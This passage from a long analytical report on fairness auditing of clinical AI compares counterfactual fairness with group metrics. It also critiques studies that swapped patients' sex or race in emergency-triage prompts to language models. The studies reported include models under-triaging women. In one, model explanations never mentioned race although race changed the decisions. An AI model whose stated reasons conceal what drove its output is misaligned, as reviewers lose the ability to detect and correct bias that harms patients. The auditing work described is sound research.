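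That works better for loans than for heart disease, because no fund can absorb the harm of a missed heart attack. Silva's other suggestion, to keep the ordinary prediction as a check for extreme cases, is more useful in a hospital. If being male raises the risk of a disease, a counterfactually fair score has to leave out that part of the risk, so the doctor will also need to see the ordinary score.

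## Does passing one test guarantee passing another?

A tool can pass one fairness test and fail another badly, even when both tests use the same patients. An auditor can sometimes infer one result from the other, but only by making assumptions about how the patients' records were produced.

### Flips that cancel out

Suppose a model reads 1,000 patient notes, each in two versions, one for a woman and one for a man. In 200 notes about chest pain, it marks only the man's version as urgent. In 200 notes about abdominal pain, it marks only the woman's version as urgent. Of the other 600 notes, it marks both versions as urgent in 100 and neither version in 500.

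The model marks 300 of the women's versions and 300 of the men's versions as urgent, so the selection rates match at 30 percent. The directional ratio is 1, but the flip rate is 40 percent. An auditor who separated the notes by complaint would see that all the chest-pain flips go against women and all the abdominal flips go against men. Without that breakdown, only the flip rate would reveal a problem.

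Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the 8.7 percent rerun rate mentioned earlier. They warn that a test of direction can miss opposing effects like these. The flip rate can pick them up, but not very sensitively. For a yes-or-no decision on one patient,

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \text{noise floor} + \delta^2$$

Here $\delta$ is how much the probability of "urgent" changes with the stated sex, and the noise floor is how often two runs of the same version disagree, averaged over the two versions. Suppose the model is less consistent than before, and marks a chest-pain note as urgent 60 percent of the time for a man and 40 percent for a woman. Two runs of the same version disagree 48 percent of the time, and a run of the man's version disagrees with a run of the woman's 52 percent of the time. The 20-point difference in the probability of "urgent"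 adds only 4 points to the flip rate.

### A tool that never flips

Tool 1 from the blood-marker example is the opposite case. It uses one threshold for both sexes, so changing only a patient's recorded sex never changes the result. But women's markers are 4 points lower on average, so the tool flags 16 percent of women and 50 percent of men.

A gap in selection rates can come from the tool's own use of sex or from differences between women's and men's records. An attribute swap detects only the tool's use of sex. In symbols, let $\hat{Y}(x,a)$ be the decision on a record $x$ with stated sex $a$. The men's selection rate minus the women's is

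$$\sum_x \left[\hat{Y}(x,m)-\hat{Y}(x,w)\right]P(x \mid w) \; + \; \sum_x \hat{Y}(x,m)\left[P(x \mid m)-P(x \mid w)\right]$$

The sum on the left is the flags gained minus the flags lost when the stated sex on women's records is changed. The sum on the right is how much more often the tool flags the real men's records than the real women's when every record is labeled as a man's. Tool 2, which flags women from 18 and men from 22, shows how the two sums can offset each other. All figures are in percentage points.

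| | From the tool's use of sex | From differences between records | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with cancelling flips, same notes for both sexes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool 1 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Tool 2 | −24 | 24 | 0 |

An auditor can infer demographic parity from a flip rate of zero only by assuming that the rest of the record is unrelated to sex. *CAFP* (2026) describes a method that averages a model's predictions for both values of a protected attribute, and proves that the result satisfies demographic parity if the attribute is independent of all other features and the groups are equal in size. Few medical records would meet the independence condition, since blood results, prescriptions and diagnoses all differ between women and men.

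Equal error rates and calibration within groups require other assumptions, which Pfohl and colleagues set out in their 2025 paper. A tool that ignores sex satisfies equalized odds, even if it predicts poorly, when ill women's records look like ill men's and healthy women's look like healthy men's. Such a tool is calibrated within groups if women and men with the same record have the same risk and the tool makes the best possible use of that record. Both assumptions about records are doubtful in heart disease, because the same troponin level may mean different things in women and men.

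### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are nearly equivalent. Equivalence would be very convenient, because demographic parity is much easier to check.

Their argument that counterfactual fairness implies parity is fairly intuitive. If a tool is counterfactually fair, then turning every woman in the data into the man she would have been doesn't change the share of them that the tool flags. If these imagined men resemble the real men, the tool must flag the real men at the same rate. Writing $\hat{Y}_m$ for the decision that a patient would get as a man,

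$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid w) = P(\hat{Y}_m=1 \mid w) = P(\hat{Y}_m=1 \mid m) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid m)$$

Counterfactual fairness justifies only the first equals sign. The second needs an assumption called ignorability, which here means that the women, had they been men, would on average have been like the actual men. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, compare this to a randomized trial, where assigning the drug by chance makes the two groups comparable. They accept the assumption as roughly true for sex at birth in a whole population, but it often fails among the people selected into a data set. They prove that, in this setting, every counterfactually fair tool satisfies parity in the data if and only if ignorability holds among the people selected.

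For example, suppose women with chest pain wait longer than men before going to hospital, so their average background level is 18 instead of 16. Tool 2 flags both sexes at a background level of 18 or more. It now flags 50 percent of women and 31 percent of men because the women who arrive are sicker, but it is still counterfactually fair under the original equation.

Sometimes the data can rule out ignorability. Suppose a heart registry includes men at twice the rate of women. Under ignorability, every woman's chance of being in the registry would double if she were a man. But if the registry enrols every woman whose troponin is above some level, those women already have a 100 percent chance, which can't double. Fawkes and colleagues used this kind of check on Adult, a set of American census records often used in fairness research, and found that no causal model of the usual type could give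 the right counterfactuals for sex.

Silva gives another reason why the implication can fail. A counterfactually fair tool may use facts that precede the protected attribute. A child's race doesn't cause the income her parents had before she was born, but in the United States the two are correlated. A tool that uses this income can be counterfactually fair and still select children of different races at different rates.

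Rosenblatt and Witter's converse, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, is much weaker. They take any tool that satisfies parity and define its output as the patient's hidden background. If a new tool repeats this "background", its output can't change with sex, so it is counterfactually fair. Silva objects that calling a number a background variable doesn't make it a cause of anything. In the chest-pain example, Rosenblatt and Witter would be defining the tool's score as the state of the patient's heart.

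Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a tool with parity can fail counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the causal model. Their theorem covers the case where they can choose the model. Auditors can't choose how sex affects troponin, so for them parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the equivalence of parity and counterfactual fairness as proven, and dismisses counterfactual fairness partly on that basis.

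### A correlation that no data can reveal

Silva's counterexample to the converse grants ignorability, and parity still isn't enough. Give every patient two marker values, $X_w$ as a woman and $X_m$ as a man. Both follow bell curves, with means $\mu_w$ and $\mu_m$ and standard deviations $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_m$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The hospital sees only the value for the patient's actual sex. The tool scores patients by how far they are from the average for their own sex:

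$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

This score follows the same bell curve in women and men, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any shared threshold selects the same share of women as of men, so the tool satisfies demographic parity.

If a woman's score is $z$, the properties of bell curves imply that the score she would have had as a man has mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. It is certain to equal $z$ only if $\rho = 1$. Hospital data give both means and both standard deviations, but not $\rho$.

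Tool 2 is this standardized score with a threshold of 0.5. It flags 31 percent of each sex whatever the correlation, so its selection rates do not show what share of women would get a different decision if they were men. That share rises from 0 to 43 percent as the correlation falls from 1 to 0, as the earlier table showed.

Parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong enough assumptions. If being male adds exactly 4 points to everyone's marker, and the developer considers only scores that are linear in sex and the marker, then every such score that satisfies parity depends only on $X - 4A$, the patient's background level. This result relies on the shift being the same for everyone. As Silva puts it, strong causal assumptions imply that parity implies counterfactual fairness, which is far less interesting than a general equivalence.

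In the causal model used in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity among people with the same value of a background variable. The paper gets this result by drawing new random noise for the counterfactual record instead of keeping the noise in the person's real record. This choice affects how closely the two records resemble each other, so an auditor who kept some of the original noise could reach a different verdict.

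### Which group metric matches which flaw in the data?

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that counterfactual fairness can coincide with demographic parity or with another group metric, depending on why group and label are associated in the data.

They separate out the part of the record that the protected attribute doesn't affect, here called $V$. In their setting, a counterfactually fair tool uses only $V$. With $Y$ as the recorded label and $\perp$ meaning "is independent of", the theorem matches each metric to a condition that the causal diagram must imply:

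- Demographic parity requires $V \perp A$.
- Equalized odds requires $V \perp A \mid Y$, meaning independence among patients with the same label.
- Calibration requires $Y \perp A \mid V$, meaning that patients with the same $V$ have the same chance of a positive label in both groups.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 200 people of each sex are ill. A tool flags carriers of a gene variant. Sex doesn't affect who carries the variant. In each sex, the tool flags 160 of the 200 ill people and 80 of the 800 healthy people, so with complete data it passes every group metric. The table shows what an auditor would find after three different problems with the women's data. Each cell gives the women's figure, then the men's.

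| Flaw in the data | Selection rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors never diagnose half of the ill women | 24%, 24% | 80%, 80% | 18%, 10% | 33%, 67% |
| Half of the healthy women are missing | 33%, 24% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 80%, 67% |
| Half of the women without the variant are missing | 39%, 24% | 89%, 80% | 18%, 10% | 67%, 67% |

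Anthis and Veitch call missed diagnoses measurement error. Sex affects the label but not the disease, so a counterfactually fair tool is sure to satisfy only demographic parity. The tool appears to give women more false alarms because it flags ill women who were never diagnosed.

Data that lack healthy women are an example of selection on the label. Anthis and Veitch illustrate this with laboratory tests, which people are more likely to have if they are ill or, perhaps, well off. A data set built from the results then contains too few healthy people from the group that gets tested less. The tool appears to favour women when judged by selection rate, but it still satisfies equalized odds.

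When women without the gene variant are missing, the sample is selected on the predictors. A specialist clinic, for example, might see men with or without risk factors but few women without them. Women and men with the same gene status still have the same risk, so the tool stays calibrated, but its selection and error rates differ between the sexes.

The theorem also assumes that the protected attribute has no hidden cause in common with the record or the label. In addition, the association between group and label must be "purely spurious", meaning that once the auditor knows a patient's group, only $V$ carries any further information about the label. This is a severe restriction in medicine because it excludes diseases that sex influences through biology, for example by changing a blood marker that in turn raises the risk.

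The remaining assumption, faithfulness, is that causal effects don't exactly cancel. Without it, a counterfactually fair tool still passes the matching metric, but a tool that passes the metric needn't be counterfactually fair. Researchers usually defend faithfulness by saying that exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence. That defence fails when a developer has tuned a tool until the group rates match, because the developer has then produced the cancellation on purpose. In Tool 2, for instance, the use of sex removes 24 points and the difference in records adds 24. Silva makes the same criticism of building a predictor to satisfy parity. Passing the matching metric is therefore poor evidence of counterfactual fairness when a developer has tuned the tool to pass it.

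Anthis and Veitch tested the theorem on the Adult data with an invented protected attribute and three deliberately introduced flaws. With measurement error, their counterfactually fair model had a gap of 0.0005 in selection rates but 0.82 in calibration. With selection on the label, the gap was 0.002 in equalized odds and 0.13 in selection rates. With selection on the predictors, it was 0.004 in calibration and 0.14 in selection rates. These results agree with the theorem, but auditors aren't told which flaw hospital data have, and the data may well have several at once.

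### Failing tells an auditor more than passing

If counterfactual fairness implies parity under certain assumptions, then a tool that fails parity under those assumptions can't be counterfactually fair. An auditor can therefore use a parity test to rule out counterfactual fairness without estimating anyone's counterfactual record. A tool that passes parity may still be counterfactually unfair.

In 1973, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) prove that full counterfactual fairness implies parity here if sex shares no hidden cause with the other variables and the data have no selection bias. Under those assumptions, the gap rules out full counterfactual fairness but not the path-specific kind, which allows sex to affect admission through the choice of department.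 Men's and women's admission rates within departments were similar, but Bhadane and colleagues conclude only that fairness is "undecidable", because an unfair process could have produced the same figures. In one of their constructed examples, sex changes every individual decision, but a hidden coin toss determines the direction, so the changes cancel out, as in the 400 flipped notes.

Whether a failed test shows unfairness can also depend on the assumptions. Bhadane and colleagues studied a Dutch university that awarded top honours to 6.6 percent of its male doctoral students and 3.7 percent of its female ones, a gap that persisted within academic fields. If no hidden factor affects both a student's field and the award, the gap shows unfairness. If such a factor is possible, the verdict is again "undecidable". An auditor who compares women and men within hospital departments has the same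 problem, because an unrecorded factor, such as how ill patients looked on arrival, could affect both their department and their treatment.

A failed parity check can also expose a bad causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter rebuilt two of the law-school models that Kusner and colleagues designed to be counterfactually fair. For the model with a hidden "knowledge" trait, they found no sign that predictions differed between race and sex groups (p = 0.95). For the model with exact equations, predictions clearly differed (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵), because the background values it calculated still differed between the groups, although its equations treated them as unrelated to race and sex. So if a developer presents a tool as counterfactually fair under a causal model that implies parity, the auditor should compare selection rates between groups. A clear gap means that the tool doesn't do what the developer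 says, the causal model is wrong, or the patients in the data are a selected group.

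## What happened when several tests were run on the same triage models

Most of the tools in the last section were invented examples, but real systems also pass some fairness tests and fail others. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, ran a parity test, an attribute swap and a calibration check on five language models that assigned emergency patients an ESI level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Every model passed the parity test and failed the swap test. The disagreement between the tests is partly real, but some of it probably comes from the design of the audit.

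### Five models and 9,346 pairs

The cases came from emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. Each case gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, pain score and medications. The hospital's public database contains no names, so Young and Matthews added a first name typical of the patient's sex and race. They then wrote a second version with the other sex and a new name from the same racial group. For example, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, became DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same complaint and vital signs. Young and Matthews left 22 cases, such as prostate complaints, unpaired because changing the patient's sex would make no sense.

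Each model read every version under four conditions, for a total of 374,275 answers:

- The baseline prompt asked for an ESI level and a brief justification.
- The "chain-of-thought" prompt asked the model to reason step by step first.
- The "debiased" prompt told the model to ignore age, gender, race and name.
- The "blind" condition used the baseline prompt but removed the name, age and sex from the record.

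Young and Matthews fixed their thresholds before they ran any model. The parity gap is the difference between the shares of women and men rated ESI 1 or 2, and they accepted anything below 5 percentage points. They attributed a flip rate below 5 percent to random variation and called one above 15 percent systematic. For calibration, they took women and men whom the model had put at the same ESI level and compared the shares who were admitted, were transferred or died. The difference had to be below 3 percentage points at every level.

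They changed one part of the plan. They had meant to judge the debiasing prompts by the parity gap, but the two models in their pilot already passed that test, so they switched to flip rates and directional ratios before running the other three models. They disclose the change, and it doesn't affect the baseline results below. A directional ratio above 1 means more flips went against women than against men.

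| Model | Parity gap (points) | Flip rate | Directional ratio (95% interval) | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.1 | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 1.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.7 | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.4 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.4 | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 2.5 |

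In the most striking case, DeepSeek under-triaged the woman's version more than twice as often as the man's. But it tied for the lowest calibration gap and was well within the parity limit, so a hospital that ran only those two checks would have approved it.

### Women and men who are the same patients

Young and Matthews don't specify which cases went into the parity gap, and this matters a lot. They could have compared the women and men who actually came to the hospital. Or they could have compared all the written versions, in which nearly every patient appears once as a woman and once as a man. In that case the women and the men have exactly the same illnesses, and the parity gap reduces to

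$$\text{parity gap} = \frac{|N_m - N_w|}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $N_m$ is the number the model rated ESI 1 or 2 only when the patient was a man, and $N_w$ is the number it rated ESI 1 or 2 only when the patient was a woman. This is the average effect of the swap, so flips in opposite directions cancel out.

The published figures suggest that they used all the versions. The best evidence comes from the blind condition, in which the model is not given the patient's sex. It still receives complaints, vital signs and medications, and these differ between real women and real men. Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, analysed 389,835 visits from the same database and found that men had 16 percent higher odds than women of an urgent triage level, after matching on complaint, vital signs and several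 other factors. If the parity gap compared real women with real men, some of that difference should appear in the blind condition. But the five blind gaps were all between 0.0 and 0.7 points.

The other parity gaps also rise and fall with the surplus of flips in one direction, as the formula implies. DeepSeek with chain-of-thought had the largest surplus of the 20 combinations of model and prompt, and the only parity gap above 5 points (7.5).

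If this inference is right, the models passed a much easier test than demographic parity usually is. That test leaves out any gap that comes from differences between women's and men's records, so passing it doesn't show whether a model would rate similar shares of a hospital's actual female and male patients as urgent.

The low calibration gaps probably have the same explanation. Both versions of a case have the same outcome because they come from one real patient. Suppose a model rates 1,000 cases as ESI 2 in both versions, and the hospital admitted 580 of those patients. The model rates another 75 cases as ESI 2 only when the patient is a man, and the hospital admitted 34 of them. The admission rate at ESI 2 is then 58.0 percent for women and 57.1 percent for men. The gap is less than one point, even though all 75 flips went against women.

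DeepSeek's actual admission rates at ESI 2 were 58 percent for women and 57 percent for men, and at ESI 3 they were 43 percent for both. Real patients in this database differ more by sex. Coggan and colleagues found that 34 percent of women's visits and 38 percent of men's ended in admission, and that men still had higher odds of admission after adjustment for triage level.

A model can be well calibrated and still biased in one direction, as the invented tools showed. Young and Matthews present DeepSeek as proof of this, but if the women and the men were the same patients, the calibration check had little chance of failing. DeepSeek's pass would then be weak evidence that its levels mean the same thing for real women and real men.

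### Flips between two copies of one text

As the earlier audits showed, flip rates mean little without a noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when it is given identical text again. Young and Matthews reran identical text on only one model, Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 answers, or 0.4 percent.

For the other four models, the blind condition can serve as a rough substitute, although Young and Matthews included it as a possible remedy for bias. The two versions of a case differ only in the patient's name and sex. Blinding deletes the line that contains both, along with the age, and changes any remaining "he" or "she" to "they". Keisha's and DeShawn's records then become identical, and the example in the paper's appendix gives a single blinded version for both. A flip between the two must therefore come from instability rather than a reaction to the patient's sex.

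| Model | Flip rate, baseline | Flip rate, blind | Directional ratio, blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.99 |

On this reading, DeepSeek and Mistral flipped about as often on identical text as they did after a swap, so their flip rates are no evidence that sex mattered. About half of GPT-4.1-Nano's flips could be noise. Gemini, the exception, gave almost perfectly stable answers to identical text, so nearly all of its 11.7 percent flip rate is a reaction to the edit. Without a paraphrase control, part of that reaction could still be to the new words rather than to the patient's sex. All five blind directional ratios differ from 1 by no more than chance would explain, as expected from noise.

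The blind condition is an imperfect noise floor because a record without an age contains less information, which may make a model's answers vary more. That probably matters for Nemotron, whose agreement with the triage nurses fell by about half in the blind condition. Still, 63.5 percent is close to the 67 percent rate at which a model choosing at random among three levels would disagree with itself.

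The models were unstable even though Young and Matthews ran them at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next word. This setting doesn't guarantee identical output on shared servers. *GYROval* (2026), a paper about measuring cultural values in language models, describes an experiment in which a large open model produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. The answers became identical once the researchers stopped the calculations from depending on how the server grouped requests. Grouping alone probably couldn't explain a rate like Nemotron's.

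Before auditing children's triage, Aljohani and colleagues ran each model five times on the same records to check whether its answers were consistent. Seven of the ten models gave identical answers in all five runs. They dropped one model, which gave the same triage level all five times for fewer than 4 percent of the records.

On this reading, two of Young and Matthews' conclusions are unsupported. They credit blinding with reducing DeepSeek's directional ratio from 2.15 to 1.00. Blinding does stop a model from using the patient's stated sex, but the ratio can't measure that, because it will be near 1 for any model when the two texts are identical. They also found a ratio of 1.25 for DeepSeek when they removed the name and sex but kept the age, and concluded that age accounts for some of the bias. But both versions of a patient have the same age, so age can't favour one over the other. The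 1.25 probably arose because they compared these answers with answers to the original record, which still stated the name and sex.

### The direction holds up

Noise affects the directional results less, because random flips are equally likely to go against either sex. DeepSeek's 12.0 percent flip rate comes to about 1,120 pairs. The woman's version was rated less urgent in roughly 765 of them, and the man's in roughly 355. The net difference against women is 44 per 1,000 pairs tested, however many of the flips were noise.

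The same calculation gives 17 per 1,000 against women for Gemini and 18 per 1,000 against men for Nemotron. These effects are about the same size, even though Nemotron's ratio of 0.92 looks much milder than Gemini's 1.34 and Young and Matthews call its asymmetry small. Nemotron's ratio is closer to 1 because thousands of other flips dilute the surplus. For Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, the surplus is about 5 per 1,000, which could be chance.

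The surplus also makes it easier to compare studies. Young and Matthews describe their effects as substantially larger than those in a study of more than 150,000 admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital, where the same case got a less urgent level about 2.1 percent more often when the patient was described as a woman than as a man. But they are comparing a ratio with a difference. If the 2.1 percent means percentage points, the comparable figures are 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Gemini, so the two studies don't disagree by much.

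The imbalance was greatest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's version less urgent in 10, a ratio of 9.1. Noise can account for only about 20 of those 101 flips. If chest pain made up an eighth of the cases, as the balanced sampling implies, the rest amount to about 7 in every 100 chest-pain pairs. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Both models may be treating male sex as a clue to heart disease, but whether they should is a medical question that can't be answered by counting flips.

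Young and Matthews had also predicted a large imbalance for psychiatric complaints but didn't find one (1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini). Gemini's imbalance did grow with the patient's age, from 0.91 in patients under 45 to 2.13 in those 65 and over. They contrast this with an older study of heart attacks, in which the excess of deaths among women was greatest under age 50. But that study measured death rates rather than triage levels, so the contrast doesn't show that the models depart from what nurses do.

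To find out what the models were reacting to, Young and Matthews changed the sex and the name separately. When they switched the patient's stated sex but kept the original name, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.57. When they changed only the name, to another of the same sex and race, it was 1.02. So the stated sex matters by itself for DeepSeek, and a matching name seems to strengthen the effect.

Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Changing the sex alone flipped 19.2 percent of its answers, with no imbalance, while changing the sex and the name together flipped 11.7 percent. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name steadies the model, but much of the gap could come from a difference between online services. They ran these extra Gemini tests through a different service from the main audit, and all of them had flip rates of 18 or 19 percent, including the one that only exchanged names of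 the same sex. They used the same service for all the DeepSeek tests, so those results don't have this problem.

### Telling a model to be fair

The debiased prompt cut Gemini's parity gap from 2.1 to 0.6 points and its directional ratio from 1.34 to 1.10, with no loss of accuracy. The flip rate stayed at 11.7 percent. About 630 pairs flipped against women and 470 against men before the instruction, compared with about 570 and 520 after it. Since Gemini hardly ever changes its answer to identical text, these flips were mostly caused by the edit. Gemini is therefore a real example of parity improving because flips in opposite directions cancelled out.

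The same prompt barely helped DeepSeek, whose ratio only moved to 2.12, and it made GPT-4.1-Nano worse. GPT-4.1-Nano had been close to balanced, but with the instruction its ratio fell to 0.80 and its flip rate rose to 38.1 percent. Together these give a surplus of about 42 per 1,000 against men, nearly as large as DeepSeek's surplus against women, but GPT-4.1-Nano still passed the parity test with a gap of 2.8 points. Young and Matthews suggest that fairness instructions can draw a model's attention to the patient's sex. The new imbalance is consistent with that, but the higher flip rate could also be instability, since they didn't rerun identical text with this prompt.

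Gemini's pass under chain-of-thought prompting was the least meaningful in the study. The model rated 93 percent of patients ESI 1, or critically ill, which reduced its parity gap to 0.2 points and gave it a directional ratio of exactly 1.00. It treated women and men alike but was no use for triage, because its agreement with the nurses fell from 0.598 to 0.006 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

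Aljohani and colleagues guarded against this by adding details that should make a child's case more urgent, such as an active seizure, and checking that the triage level changed. Their steadiest model raised the urgency in every seizure case, so it wasn't steady merely because it ignored added details.

### Five copies of a model discuss a patient

Some developers now combine several copies of a model into a team, hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also corrects bias. They took 120 cases from the same Boston database and changed one word, so that "a 47-year-old White male" became "a 47-year-old Black male".

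Five copies of a model each gave a triage level independently, then revised it twice after seeing some of the others' answers. A final step turned the five answers into one decision. In the four team designs, members could see the answers of everyone else, of only two neighbours, or of only the member before them in a chain, or they could communicate only through a central member. Wang and colleagues tested five models in each design and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

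In all 20, the average decision was slightly more urgent for the Black version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of an ESI level. The largest gap came from a team of Mistral models in which each model could see all the others. The team rated the Black version as more urgent in 35 of 360 comparisons and the White version as more urgent in 10, a net difference of about 7 per 100 comparisons. In the smallest gap, also from Mistral, the Black version was rated more urgent in 20 comparisons and the White version in 13.

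One case was a man with a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 rated the version with a White patient ESI 3. Three rated the version with a Black patient ESI 2, and the other two changed to ESI 2 after seeing those three answers. Anyone who read only one of the two records would have seen all five copies agree on a reasonable answer.

Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have helped either. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their decisions, the decisions for the Black and White versions differed in 62 of 720 comparisons. The models wrote 1,983 explanations for those 62 comparisons, and none mentioned race.

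The teams were about equally accurate for both versions. On the 60 cases with a reference level, the average error differed by at most 0.044 of a level between Black and White patients in any combination. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias is in how much care the models assign, and that an accuracy test would miss it. It would, though mostly for arithmetic reasons. If a swap changes one answer in ten by one level, the average error can't change by more than 0.1. An accuracy comparison was therefore unlikely to detect a shift this small, just as the calibration check was unlikely to flag DeepSeek.

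### How much 20 out of 20 is worth

Wang and colleagues describe their figures as descriptive and base their argument on the consistent direction. But all 20 combinations used the same 120 cases, so a few unusual cases could push many of the combinations the same way. For example, one team of Llama models had 14 flips toward the Black version and none toward the White version. Each case ran three times, so as few as five cases could have produced all 14. The agreement between five models is decent evidence that the label affects these cases, but weaker evidence about patients in general.

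It also isn't clear which label changes the urgency ratings. The models rated the Hispanic version more urgent than the White version in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the Asian version more urgent in 18. Because all of these comparisons use the same White version, the models might be raising the urgency for three groups or lowering it when the word "White" appears.

The claims about team design are the weakest part. Wang and colleagues report that each model has a design that amplifies its bias, or at least fails to reduce it, and that this design differs from model to model. But the four designs are identical before discussion begins, and Mistral's gap at that stage ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across runs. After discussion it ranged from 0.019 to 0.069. Since identical set-ups differed by that much, a ranking of designs that changes with every model is probably noise.

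Telling the final step to be fair, or hiding the patient's race from it, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the five answers it received already contained the difference. Asking every member to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each member a different racial version of the patient and let the members discuss the case. With full sharing, this cut the difference between the members who saw the Black and White versions by 67 to 94 percent. They also tried leaving race out for everyone, which makes the decisions the same by construction and barely changed accuracy. When a label adds no medical information, leaving it out takes less work and is easier to check, but it does not address proxies for race.

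Among nurses' decisions at this hospital, however, Coggan and colleagues found that Black patients had 24 percent lower odds of an urgent level than white patients after matching. A hospital could therefore find that changing a patient's race to "Black" makes a model's answer more urgent, while a parity test on its actual patients shows Black patients with fewer urgent ratings. Both results could be correct, and fixing only one disparity could make the other worse.

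### From a changed level to a harmed patient

Both teams ran the models on old cases and no nurse saw the answers, so no patient waited longer because of them. The written cases lack much of what a nurse would use, such as how the patient looks, whether they can walk and how hard they are breathing. Young and Matthews deliberately included many very sick patients, with 16.8 percent at ESI 1 compared with 5.9 percent in the full database, so the surplus of 44 per 1,000 pairs can't be used to predict the surplus in an ordinary waiting room.

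More seriously, neither study establishes which of two different answers was right. If DeepSeek rates a woman with chest pain ESI 3 and the same patient described as a man ESI 2, she could wait too long for treatment. But if ESI 3 was correct, the man's rating is the error, and it disadvantages whoever waits while he goes first. Wang and colleagues likewise don't count more urgent triage as a benefit to Black patients.

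The database's admission records, which Young and Matthews had already linked to their cases, could help show which answer was wrong. If the hospital admitted most of the patients behind DeepSeek's 91 chest-pain flips, the less urgent answer for the woman was probably the mistake. Admission is an imperfect standard, since doctors may also admit women too rarely, but it would connect the flips to outcomes, as the Dallas study of paired emergency patients did.

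Errors that affect both versions equally may be a greater danger to patients. With the baseline prompt, the five models matched the nurse's level in only 35 to 44 percent of cases. Gemini, the most accurate of them, assigned ESI 2 to 78 percent of the patients whom nurses had placed at ESI 1, the level for people who need immediate life-saving treatment.

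## Is "the same patient of another race or sex" a meaningful comparison?

In the Boston triage audit, Young and Matthews changed a patient's name from Keisha to DeShawn and replaced the words for her sex. Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that the edited description is of the same patient as a man, or that any description could be. Their objection applies to both the attribute swap and causal counterfactual fairness, because both depend on how a system would treat the same patient if that patient's race or sex were different.

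### Why the imagined patient may not exist

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, starts with how statisticians define a cause. The effect of a drug on a patient $u$ is

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

where $Y_t(u)$ is her outcome with the drug and $Y_c(u)$ is her outcome without it. Both terms are about the same patient at the same time, so the subtraction makes sense only if a doctor could give or withhold the drug without changing anything that came before. Some comparisons fail this condition. Kohler-Hausmann's example is how many people would have used Washington's metro if Hillary Clinton, not Donald Trump, had taken office in January 2017. The voting, and perhaps much of the campaign, would have had to go differently too, so nobody can change the inauguration alone.

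Most statisticians who use this definition say that race can't be a cause, because nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a decision. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this reasoning makes the problem sound merely practical. In the television sketch behind her title, Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up, and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for identification. If race were only a matter of appearance, make-up would be enough to change it for an experiment.

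Her argument therefore depends on what race is. She takes the constructivist view that race is a social position produced by slavery, colonization, segregation and immigration law, not a biological trait. Race affects people's medical care from before birth, and later their schooling and housing. It also affects how others interpret everything else about them. A 23-year-old Black man would therefore have lived a different life if he had been white.

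*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to sex by distinguishing causes from constituents. A rock that causes a window to break exists separately from the window, whereas hydrogen atoms are part of what a water molecule is, so removing one leaves something other than water. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass are likewise part of what Catholicism is. A researcher who held them constant to isolate "the effect of being Catholic" would have trouble saying what was left of being Catholic.

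Causal diagrams assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change without disturbing the others. The usual diagram of the Berkeley admissions case has an arrow from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that men's tendency to apply to mathematics is part of what being a man means in this society. If that tendency disappeared, the meaning of sex would change, and so might its effects on everything else in the diagram.

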